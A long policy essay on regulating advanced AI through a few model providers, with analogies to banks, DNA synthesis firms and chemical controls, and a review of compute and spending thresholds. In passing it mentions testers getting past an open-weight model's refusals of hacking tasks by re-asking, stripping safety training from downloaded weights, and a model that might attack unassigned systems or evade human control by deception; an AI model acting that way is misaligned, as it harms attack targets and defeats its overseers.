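# Governing Advanced AI Through a Few Model Providers, or Through Every Company, User and Computer

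## What does it mean to govern AI through its providers?

Governing AI through its providers means placing the main duties for preventing dangerous uses of AI on the companies that run the most capable models, instead of on everyone who uses them. A provider is a company that runs an AI model on its own or rented machines and lets others use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples, and each also develops the models it offers. Their strongest products are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Most people reach a frontier model over the internet, through the provider's chat page or an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a hosted model), and the model itself never leaves the provider's control. If a few companies run the models and every request has to pass through them,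 rules for those companies might achieve much of what rules for everybody would.

### One request, from the laptop to the chip

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. The user may be a criminal, or a security tester the company hired to find weaknesses first, and both might type the same words. Current models can do a fair part of the job. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated corporate network that the institute uses to measure how far a model gets by itself. The full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

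The request begins on a laptop or phone, where only the user and whoever controls the device's software could read or block it. OpenAI alone says that its models reach more than one billion users, CTV News reported in 2026.

Often the user types into another firm's product, such as a coding tool, which passes the text on through the API. That firm is a deployer, a company that uses someone else's model in its own products or work. A deployer can see what its customers write, turn some of them away, or limit its product to a single task. OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses.

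The text then reaches the provider, whose machines run the trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference. The machines have to process every word, so the provider can inspect the request. It can also send the text through a classifier, a smaller automated system that labels requests or answers as allowed or dangerous, and decline to reply. Few companies are in this position. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) as probably the five developers with the most computing power in the world, though not necessarily the best models.

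Two companies sometimes share the provider's role. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services, and who can read the traffic depends on the contract. According to AWS's documentation, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models for up to 30 days (some eligible customers are exempt until the end of 2026), may have its staff review what a classifier flags, and does not pass the stored text to Anthropic. Google Cloud also stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but a customer who wants Fable 5 must agree to share them with Anthropic. For Claude on Microsoft's service, Anthropic itself processes the prompts and may retain them, as Srilakshmi C (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer. If an intruder carried out half of an attack through Amazon and half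 through Anthropic directly, neither company would have the whole record. A law that puts duties on "the provider" therefore has to specify which company it means.

Providers often run their models in data centres that belong to other companies. OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, at the end of 2025. These owners know much less about a request than the provider does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a data-centre company can learn about its customers' work from the information it already collects. The company knows whom it bills, and can probably tell whether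 a large job is training or inference and how much compute it used. To learn finer details, it would need access to the customer's code and data. It therefore cannot pick out one dangerous request. It can cut off the provider, but that would also cut off everyone else using the model.

Chips are at the bottom of the AI supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and Tom's Hardware reports that no other chip factory produces competitive volumes with processes as advanced. A chipmaker can refuse a sale, but once a chip is running in a customer's data centre, the maker ordinarily learns nothing about the requests it processes.

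The number of parties drops from a billion to a handful further down the chain, but nobody below the provider can read the request. The provider is the only place where the parties are few and the content is still readable, so many proposals treat it as a choke point, a part of a supply chain that has few parties and that most of the activity must pass through. It is less clear that most of the activity does pass through the largest providers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five richest developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to uses that are no help to an intruder, such as social networks' recommendation systems, but some goes to smaller developers and to people running models that anyone can download.

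### Where the rules could go

A government that wanted to prevent the break-in could control the few providers. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They were concerned that highly capable models could endanger public safety on a large scale, for instance by letting a non-expert design a biological weapon or by giving an attacker new ways to break into computers. They argued that voluntary commitments would probably not be enough, and proposed safety standards for the developers of such models, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and an authority that could penalise violations or require a licence.

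A government could instead regulate every company that uses AI, making each bank, hospital and software firm responsible for what it does with the technology. This suits harms that depend on the setting. For example, a model provider that sees a bank's list of loan applicants cannot easily tell whether the bank is treating them lawfully, but the bank's regulator can find out. Regulating companies does very little, however, to stop a hacker who works alone and has no licence that a regulator could revoke.

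Or it could monitor every individual and every computer. This is the only one of the three approaches that would reach a person running a downloaded model on a private machine, but it would require monitoring ordinary people on a scale few of them would accept.

The two approaches can be combined. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies, and Heim and colleagues offer their data-centre checks as a supplement to rules for developers. People disagree about which approach to rely on most for the most dangerous uses, and the answer depends largely on whether a provider can actually withhold what it offers.

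### Why a hosted model can be controlled and a downloaded one cannot

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sends users only the model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) gave the early account of how this difference could be used to control AI. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, observed that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which people can use. Until then, AI researchers had mostly debated whether a laboratory should publish the information or withhold it. Shevlane argued that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms of a building,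 and he called this structured access.

Governing AI through its providers requires two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building a copy of it, to escape the use controls. Use controls alone give a developer very little control, since anyone with the weights can train the restrictions away.

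Publishing a model with part of it withheld does not solve the problem either. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the final piece of code that produces text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users either could not generate any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a working chatbot. He argues that no level of disclosure of this kind of "how to" knowledge allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

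A hosted model avoids this because the provider's machines compute every answer. In the case of the break-in, the provider can refuse the request. It can also monitor the account, notice that twenty harmless-looking questions add up to an attack, and ban the user. If a capability turns out to be worse than expected, the provider can change the rules or withdraw the model. OpenAI was already doing some of this with GPT-3, the language model it opened to approved customers in 2020. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it prohibited (such as spam) and those it would judge case by case. Such rules are easy to change because customers don't have to install anything. AWS, for example, stated in an earlier version of its documentation that it stored no prompts and that no human reviewed them, but for the newest Claude models it now stores prompts and reserves the right to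 have people review them.

A provider has none of these powers over a downloaded model. AISI points out that monitoring, classifiers and bans work only for a company that controls access, and a developer cannot recall copies that other people already have. The model's own training to decline harmful requests remains, but someone with the weights can often undo it without much trouble. AISI's testers did not need to do so with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they could get past its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times. Shevlane lists some technical protections for software that runs on the user's own hardware, including encrypted weights and licence keys, but he considers such software difficult to protect.

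This permanence also makes open-weight models attractive, because a firm can keep its data in-house and build on a model that no provider can change or take away. But it also means that a provider can control a dangerous capability only until someone publishes the weights of a model that matches it. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that this takes four to seven months for hacking skills.

### Kraakman's four conditions

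Shevlane expected the complaint that structured access hands power to technology companies. He replied, in part, that governments can set the terms, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Lawyers would call the shop a gatekeeper, a third party that can prevent someone else's wrongdoing by withholding a product or service. In the standard analysis, *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who did not commit the misconduct but could have disrupted it by refusing to cooperate. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set and applies them to the internet, and they carry over to AI quite well.

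Regulating through the provider is justified only if the misconduct is serious and ordinary penalties can't deter it. If the police could reliably catch network intruders, there would be little reason to involve the provider. Zittrain notes that the internet let individuals do substantial harm at a distance without being easily identified, and an AI model that does most of the technical work presumably lets more people try. For AI, the question is which uses are serious enough. Breaking into a hospital's network surely is, but cheating on homework isn't.

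Kraakman also requires that gatekeepers lack sufficient reason to act on their own. The evidence on this is mixed. Providers already filter requests and suspend accounts without being legally required to, and a provider whose model was used to help shut down a hospital would suffer for it. But a provider also earns money from every customer it accepts, and it loses business when its safeguards annoy honest customers. It is unclear whether it would still do enough if a competitor did less.

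His third condition is the hardest to meet for AI. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what alternatives the market offers. One provider's refusal achieves little if the intruder can use another provider's model or download one that is nearly as good, so controlling four careful providers out of five might accomplish almost nothing.

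Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost, which for Kraakman includes the burden on innocent third parties. A provider would have to tell criminals from hired testers among a billion users, without reading everyone's conversations or turning away thousands of legitimate customers. The burden depends on the role the law assigns. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, such as a failed identity check. A chaperone follows a client's conduct over time, as when a provider monitors a long series of requests. A whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities. Chaperoning catches more misconduct than identity checks do, but it intrudes much more on every user.

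### Harm from users and harm from the provider

In Kraakman's scheme, the person who can block misconduct is separate from the person who might commit it. An accountant can refuse to approve a client's false books, for example, but nobody would let accountants be the only auditors of their own books.

AI providers are in both positions. A provider is well placed to police the outside danger of a user who wants to break into a network. But the model has the same hacking skill inside the company before any customer can use it. During testing, it might attack a system that nobody told it to attack, or the company's own staff might misuse it. Anderljung and colleagues include evading human control through deception among the dangerous capabilities that a frontier model could have. In such cases there may be no customer to ban, and the company may be the only party that knows what happened. It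 also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting by AI companies may be unreliable as the incentives to obscure bad results grow.

This second danger calls for outside oversight. Anderljung and colleagues recommend independent experts who examine models before release, protection for whistleblowers, and a regulator with its own powers. Heim and colleagues would also use data-centre owners' records, which could reveal a large training run that a developer had failed to report. But these owners are often not independent of the developers. Google and Meta mostly use their own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon are close partners of the developers who rent from them. Heim and colleagues therefore want the same rules to cover a company's use of its own machines and a customer's use of them.

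Downloadable models affect the two dangers differently. They weaken a provider's control over users, because a banned user can download a model instead. They do much less to weaken the case for inspecting the companies. The most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have consistently been closed, so any harm from a new capability will probably become possible first inside one of a few companies, months before anyone can download an equally capable model.

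## Have controls on a few intermediaries worked in other industries?

For decades, governments have made banks, chemical suppliers and other intermediaries responsible for their customers' conduct, and researchers have measured some of the results. The most encouraging evidence comes from an effort to stop people from selling counterfeit goods through spam email.

### The banks behind spam

A spammer who sells fake Viagra needs a web address, a server, someone to ship the pills and a bank that can take credit card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), tried to find out which of these would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months of 2010, had software visit the sites, and worked out which sales networks were behind them. Then they went shopping. They placed more than 100 orders, and for 76 of them they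 obtained records that identified the seller's bank. Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and just three handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. (The researchers weighted this share by the volume of spam, and assumed that all sites under one brand used the same bank. Their purchases almost always bore this out.)

Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses. But a spammer who lost an address could buy another for under a dollar, whereas a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept placing orders for four more months, during which many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study.

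The banks had little reason to turn this business away. Processors that catered to risky merchants could charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. The banks' incentives changed in 2010 and 2011, when Visa increased its fines and the White House helped brand owners and card networks agree on a complaints procedure. A brand owner could now make an undercover purchase and report it to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and demand that it act.

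In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales networks for two years. In all but a few cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. What sellers did next depended on the product. Online credit card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote one participant on a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. One major software company had complained about every network that sold its products, and then about each new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky clients no longer wanted the networks' business.

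Pharmacies withstood complaints much better. After a bank closed a pharmacy's account because of a complaint, the researchers' next order went through a different bank in 25 of 32 cases and failed in only four. Orders failed no more often than they did after pharmacy accounts closed without a complaint. Most pharmacies could change banks, even though a seller could forfeit more than $1 million that the old bank was holding to cover refunds.

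Sellers also adapted to evade these controls. In 2010 they labelled close to 90% of pharmacy transactions correctly, but by mid-2012 they were disguising nearly 70% of recent ones as groceries, cosmetics or something else. One software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Two others dropped the complaining company's products and kept selling those of other companies. Some pharmacies demanded identity documents to keep out undercover buyers, but they lost many sales as a result, and one marketer wrote that only about 10% of his orders were still going through. By 2016, specialised middlemen were offering shops selling counterfeits card processing designed to survive complaints (McCoy, 2016).

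The payment controls still made an illegal business slower, riskier and less profitable, which an outright ban on spam had not done, at a cost of a few tens of dollars per test purchase. They also deterred customers who had another way to pay. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, examined the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal and switched to Bitcoin, most customers who had used ordinary payment methods did not follow, apparently because many of them found Bitcoin too much trouble.

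### Banks and money laundering

Banks' duties to prevent money laundering are broader, and closer to what a law might require of AI providers. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments require banks to do know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is, and sometimes what they intend, before serving them), and to report cash transactions above $10,000 and anything suspicious. Almost every country has some version of the duty to report suspicious activity.

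Banks have filed many reports. In fiscal year 2025, banks and other businesses sent 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects them (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Banks in the Netherlands reported more than 530,000 unusual transactions in 2024, up from nearly 250,000 in 2020, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026). Eight Dutch banks had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff on this work. The banks put their compliance costs at about €1.6 billion in 2024, up from €1.16 billion three years earlier.

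Anti-money-laundering controls recover a tiny share of criminal money. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. The underlying figures, quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, are about $3 billion intercepted out of $3 trillion a year, and more than $300 billion in compliance costs. Pol warned that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Official European estimates of the share recovered are about ten times higher. Europol calculated that 98.9% of estimated criminal profits in the EU escaped confiscation, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*, and the news service Agence Europe more recently gave a confiscation rate of less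 than 2%. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, reported in November 2025 that more than 80% of jurisdictions had low or moderate effectiveness at recovering criminal assets (FATF 2025).

Recovered money is a rather unfair measure, though, because a control can deter crime without confiscating anything. The finance blog Moneyness (2023) points out that Dutch drug traffickers pay underground brokers to handle their banknotes because they can't deposit them, an expense that acts as a tax on trafficking. The argument is reasonable, but Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive.

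They did find evidence that the system helps the police catch criminals. According to FinCEN, 11.7% of the cases that the US tax authority's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025 began with a bank report, which is a real contribution, though a modest one for the price. FinCEN also found that 88.6% of the cases had at least one report associated with the main subject. That is weaker evidence, because banks file more than 26 million reports a year and many suspects will have one whether or not it helped the investigation.

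Filing more suspicious transaction reports doesn't seem to produce more convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared 28 EU countries using reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but the relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between countries and the general upward trend over time. The data are old and don't measure crimes that the reports deterred, but they give little support to judging banks by how many reports they file.

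*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) explains why banks might file so much anyway. A bank faces a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be criminal, while reporting an innocent one costs it almost nothing. If the fines are large enough, the bank will file reports on transactions it barely suspects, and investigators will have trouble finding the useful reports among the rest. Bank staff told Jensen et al. that they call such filings "defensive reports".

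Large fines did not make every bank careful. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy in October 2024 and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. It had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over a decade while its compliance programme remained adequate on paper, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). In April 2026 FinCEN proposed judging banks more by outcomes than by procedures, and reserving enforcement for serious or systemic failures.

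### Customers whom banks would rather not have

A cautious bank can also protect itself by refusing or dropping customers. The Netherlands Court of Audit interviewed former politicians, religious institutions and hospitality businesses about their dealings with banks. Some politicians and religious groups could not open accounts or lost the ones they had. Banks asked mosques about ordinary transactions but did not ask the Catholic and Protestant churches in the audit such questions. Of the reports the auditors examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, well above the share of the population with a migration background. The auditors considered this a possible sign of discrimination but could not establish the cause. Most restaurants and bars did not find the checks especially burdensome, although their sector is officially classed as high-risk for money laundering.

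Governments sometimes push banks in this direction. In 2013 the US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment companies that processed withdrawals for fraudulent merchants. Its aim was similar to that of the spam complaints, and some of the targets deserved scrutiny. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, for example, settled allegations that it had ignored clear signs of fraud by merchants whose payments it handled.

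The department sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and processors. Around the same time, bank examiners circulated a list of "high-risk" merchant categories that included both scams and legal businesses such as payday lenders and sellers of firearms and tobacco. A bank that had received a subpoena and seen the list could easily conclude that it was safest to drop a whole category. Republicans on the House oversight committee accused the department of trying to destroy lawful industries it disliked. The department's internal ethics office found no evidence that its lawyers had improperly targeted lawful lenders, but the department disowned the programme in 2017.

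The pressure did reach lawful firms, though it may have hurt them less than either side assumed. In *Defunding Controversial Industries*, Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues used confidential supervisory data to track business loans. Banks under scrutiny lent less to firms in the disfavoured industries and ended relationships with some of them, but most of the firms then borrowed on similar terms from other banks. Switching banks helped lawful firms such as gun shops, but a fraudster could presumably have switched too. The study is also limited evidence about customers with fewer options, such as a small mosque that several banks have refused.

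### Companies that make DNA to order

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. A few of those sequences could help someone recreate a dangerous virus. The companies are well placed to notice these orders because they see each sequence before they make the DNA. Their software compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and when it finds a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to buy the DNA.

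Much of the gene synthesis industry screens voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which formed in 2009, agree to screen both orders and customers, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. The remaining companies have made no such commitment, so members pay for checks that their competitors can skip.

The rules that governments had adopted by the end of 2025 did not close this gap. A 2024 US framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened, but companies selling to private customers had no duty to screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain's 2024 guidance was voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, as part of a wider biotechnology law that still needed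 approval from the European Parliament and member states.

Companies that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In a test that the FBI knew about, a team led by Kevin Esvelt at MIT ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A real attacker might have had more difficulty, because the team was not anonymous. Known attempts are so rare that nobody has a good measure of how many attackers screening deters. Some buyers could also avoid the companies by using machines that print DNA in their own laboratories, unless the manufacturers build screening into the machines.

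### Ingredients for methamphetamine

Controls on drug ingredients have a clearer record. In 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that it believed supplied more than half of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine in the country. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effect using price records, hospital data and arrests. The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved.

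The shortage didn't last, because producers found other sources. The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to their earlier levels within 18 months.

Congress later required pharmacies to keep certain cold medicines behind the counter, check buyers' identity and limit how much each could purchase. The number of small home laboratories fell at first, but some producers got around the limits by sending groups of people from shop to shop. Large Mexican producers took over more of the market, and when Mexico restricted the same ingredient, they switched to a different recipe. Americans still have to show identification to buy these medicines, but methamphetamine is cheap and very pure again. The 1995 operation did reduce harm for some months, which would matter a great deal if a government could use that time well.

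### Few substitutes, visible misuse and a reason to act

The number of intermediaries seems to matter less than how hard they are to replace. One company registered a large share of spammers' web addresses, and two suppliers provided most of the ingredients for a drug, but their customers soon found replacements. Banks willing to serve counterfeiters were scarce and slow to replace. The customer's determination also matters. Most people who wanted to knock a website offline would not bother to pay in Bitcoin, but a drug trafficker will pay a broker to move his cash. Refusals by AI providers would probably deter a casual troublemaker for much longer than a well-funded criminal group.

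Slow enforcement also works better against some crimes than others. Closing a fake-pill seller's bank account after 30 days still hurts the business, which needs a working account every day, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need a provider to fail only once.

Misuse is easiest to stop when the intermediary can recognise it. An undercover purchase of pirated software leaves little doubt that the seller is breaking the law, whereas laundered money looks like legitimate money. AI requests fall somewhere in between, since a criminal and a hired security tester may type the same words.

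Gatekeepers also respond specifically to what they are penalised for. Banks closed spammers' accounts when a complaint named the account and they faced a fine for ignoring it. When they were penalised for failing to report suspicious activity, they sent millions of reports and turned away customers who looked risky. A law that punished AI providers for every dangerous user they missed would probably have a similar effect. A regulator could instead borrow the brand owners' method by posing as a customer, sending requests that a provider has promised to refuse, and penalising the provider if it keeps answering them.

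## Which companies would be covered, and who would check them?

The shortest plausible list of companies for a regulator to test in this way is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who heads the think tank's technology policy work, says these three have a clear lead among American developers. He adds that Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing frontier models, as are DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. xAI, one of the five developers with the most computing power, probably belongs on this longer list too.

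Capability rankings point to a similar group of companies. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. In Epoch AI's data, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154. A year later *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and within a week Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. A list of frontier companies from 2025 would need few changes now, even though a list of their models would be useless.

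One could also count the companies that have published a policy on handling dangerous capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They included Naver, Cohere and G42, which are not usually counted among the leaders, but no Chinese developer. The policies are largely voluntary, so a law that covered only the companies with a policy would give the others a reason not to write one.

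Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. If Chinese companies are included, a regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen, about the same as the number of banks that handled the spammers' payments.

### Counting training operations

A statute that covers only the leading companies needs a measurable way to identify them. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

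| Rule | Compute test | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can add less compute-intensive models; a developer can contest its coverage | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
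| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same revenue test, after amendments | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequences | None | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the general American one, so it covers more models. The revenue test in California and New York exempts a university or start-up that trains one very large model.

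These tests missed a lot. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Developers usually keep such figures secret, and outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's. A regulator without access to the company's records could easily have made the same mistake.

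"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a LessWrong comment (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). If they are, Anthropic remains a covered company in California. But SB 53 attaches important duties, including incident reports, to models above the line, so the rest of Anthropic's products might not be subject to them. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reported that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the 10²⁶ line had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

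Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. The investor David Sacks objected that a draft federal bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A revenue test like California's would address much of his objection.

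A lower compute threshold would also need to be revised regularly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match an existing model with a tenth of the compute after roughly 15 months, which would cancel the effect of lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

Kaplan's data also show that later stages of training can add a lot of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The main difference was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining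 alone might push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

### Covering the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted much of this trouble before Ball joined the White House's science and technology office. Their main example was OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1. It was almost certainly below the 10²⁶ threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, partly because it spent longer on each answer. This uses inference compute, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

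They also doubt that regulators could count the operations consistently. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether a model's total includes the operations another model used to write its practice material. They would also have to decide how to count a training run that fails halfway and has to restart, or a model that keeps learning while customers use it. A legislature could answer these questions, but different states might answer them differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

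A law could cover any model with a specified dangerous ability, such as being able to help build a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason to test less, because finding such an ability would bring them under the law. Less testing would also leave outsiders less informed, since they currently depend on developers for much of what they know about the models.

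They propose entity-based regulation instead, rules that apply to a company because of its size or its spending on AI. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can become risky overnight if the bank mismanages something else. For this reason, regulators supervise many financial companies as a whole under American law. Drugs, by contrast, can be approved one at a time because a drug's formula stays the same after it leaves the factory.

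Rules that cover the whole company would address dangers that rules about individual models miss. A foreign government might steal a training method before anyone has used it in a large model. A company might hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal committee meant to catch saboteurs. It might own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has some, which would be dangerous if used together. Covering the company also removes the need to decide when an altered model counts as new. The developer could report at regular intervals on all the models it is training, storing or running, and separately when it makes a major decision.

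The leading companies spend far more than the proposed $1 billion trigger. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI). But the same analysis put Anthropic's spending at $433 million in all of 2023, when it was already a well-known frontier developer. Depending on its other research costs, the trigger might well not have covered the company that year.

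A company could try to stay under the limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this problem is manageable, because courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and there are so few frontier developers that a sham split would be obvious.

A newcomer that really does spend little is harder to deal with. As training becomes more efficient, a small company could build a model as dangerous as last year's best for well under $1 billion, and it would have no obligations to the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that governments would still need to supervise the largest developers, whose models would pose new risks first, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. Strict limits on who may possess powerful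 models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they recommend massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

Their reply is persuasive about the largest companies, but it leaves the newcomer unregulated. A law could use both criteria, covering every company that spends more than a set amount and any smaller one whose model scores high enough on a test of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan are cautious about the second criterion because the science of measuring dangerous abilities is unsettled. If the government ran the test, companies would at least gain less by not testing their own models.

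### Government testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models before their public release, by agreement with the developers. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes licensing AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models available for these tests since 2024, and many other leading laboratories joined later. The institute favours sharing any model with materially new capabilities with officials a few weeks before release, so that they have time to identify threats and prepare.

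President Trump made pre-release access a formal policy on 2 June 2026. His Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The government also helps choose those partners, who are meant to use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

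Under the order, a model with strong hacking skills would qualify even if it took little compute to train. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the president could not have created one without an existing statute to rely on or a new law from Congress, and the order cites no such statute.

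Conner argues that the administration created a licensing system anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Conner thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because every developer has now learned what may happen to a company that declines to cooperate.

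Conner is probably right about GPT-5.6, which reached the public about two weeks late and only after officials agreed. His evidence does not show that officials would have punished OpenAI for refusing, or that they have approved every important release since. He makes the same case in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare, but that article is not independent support because he wrote both.

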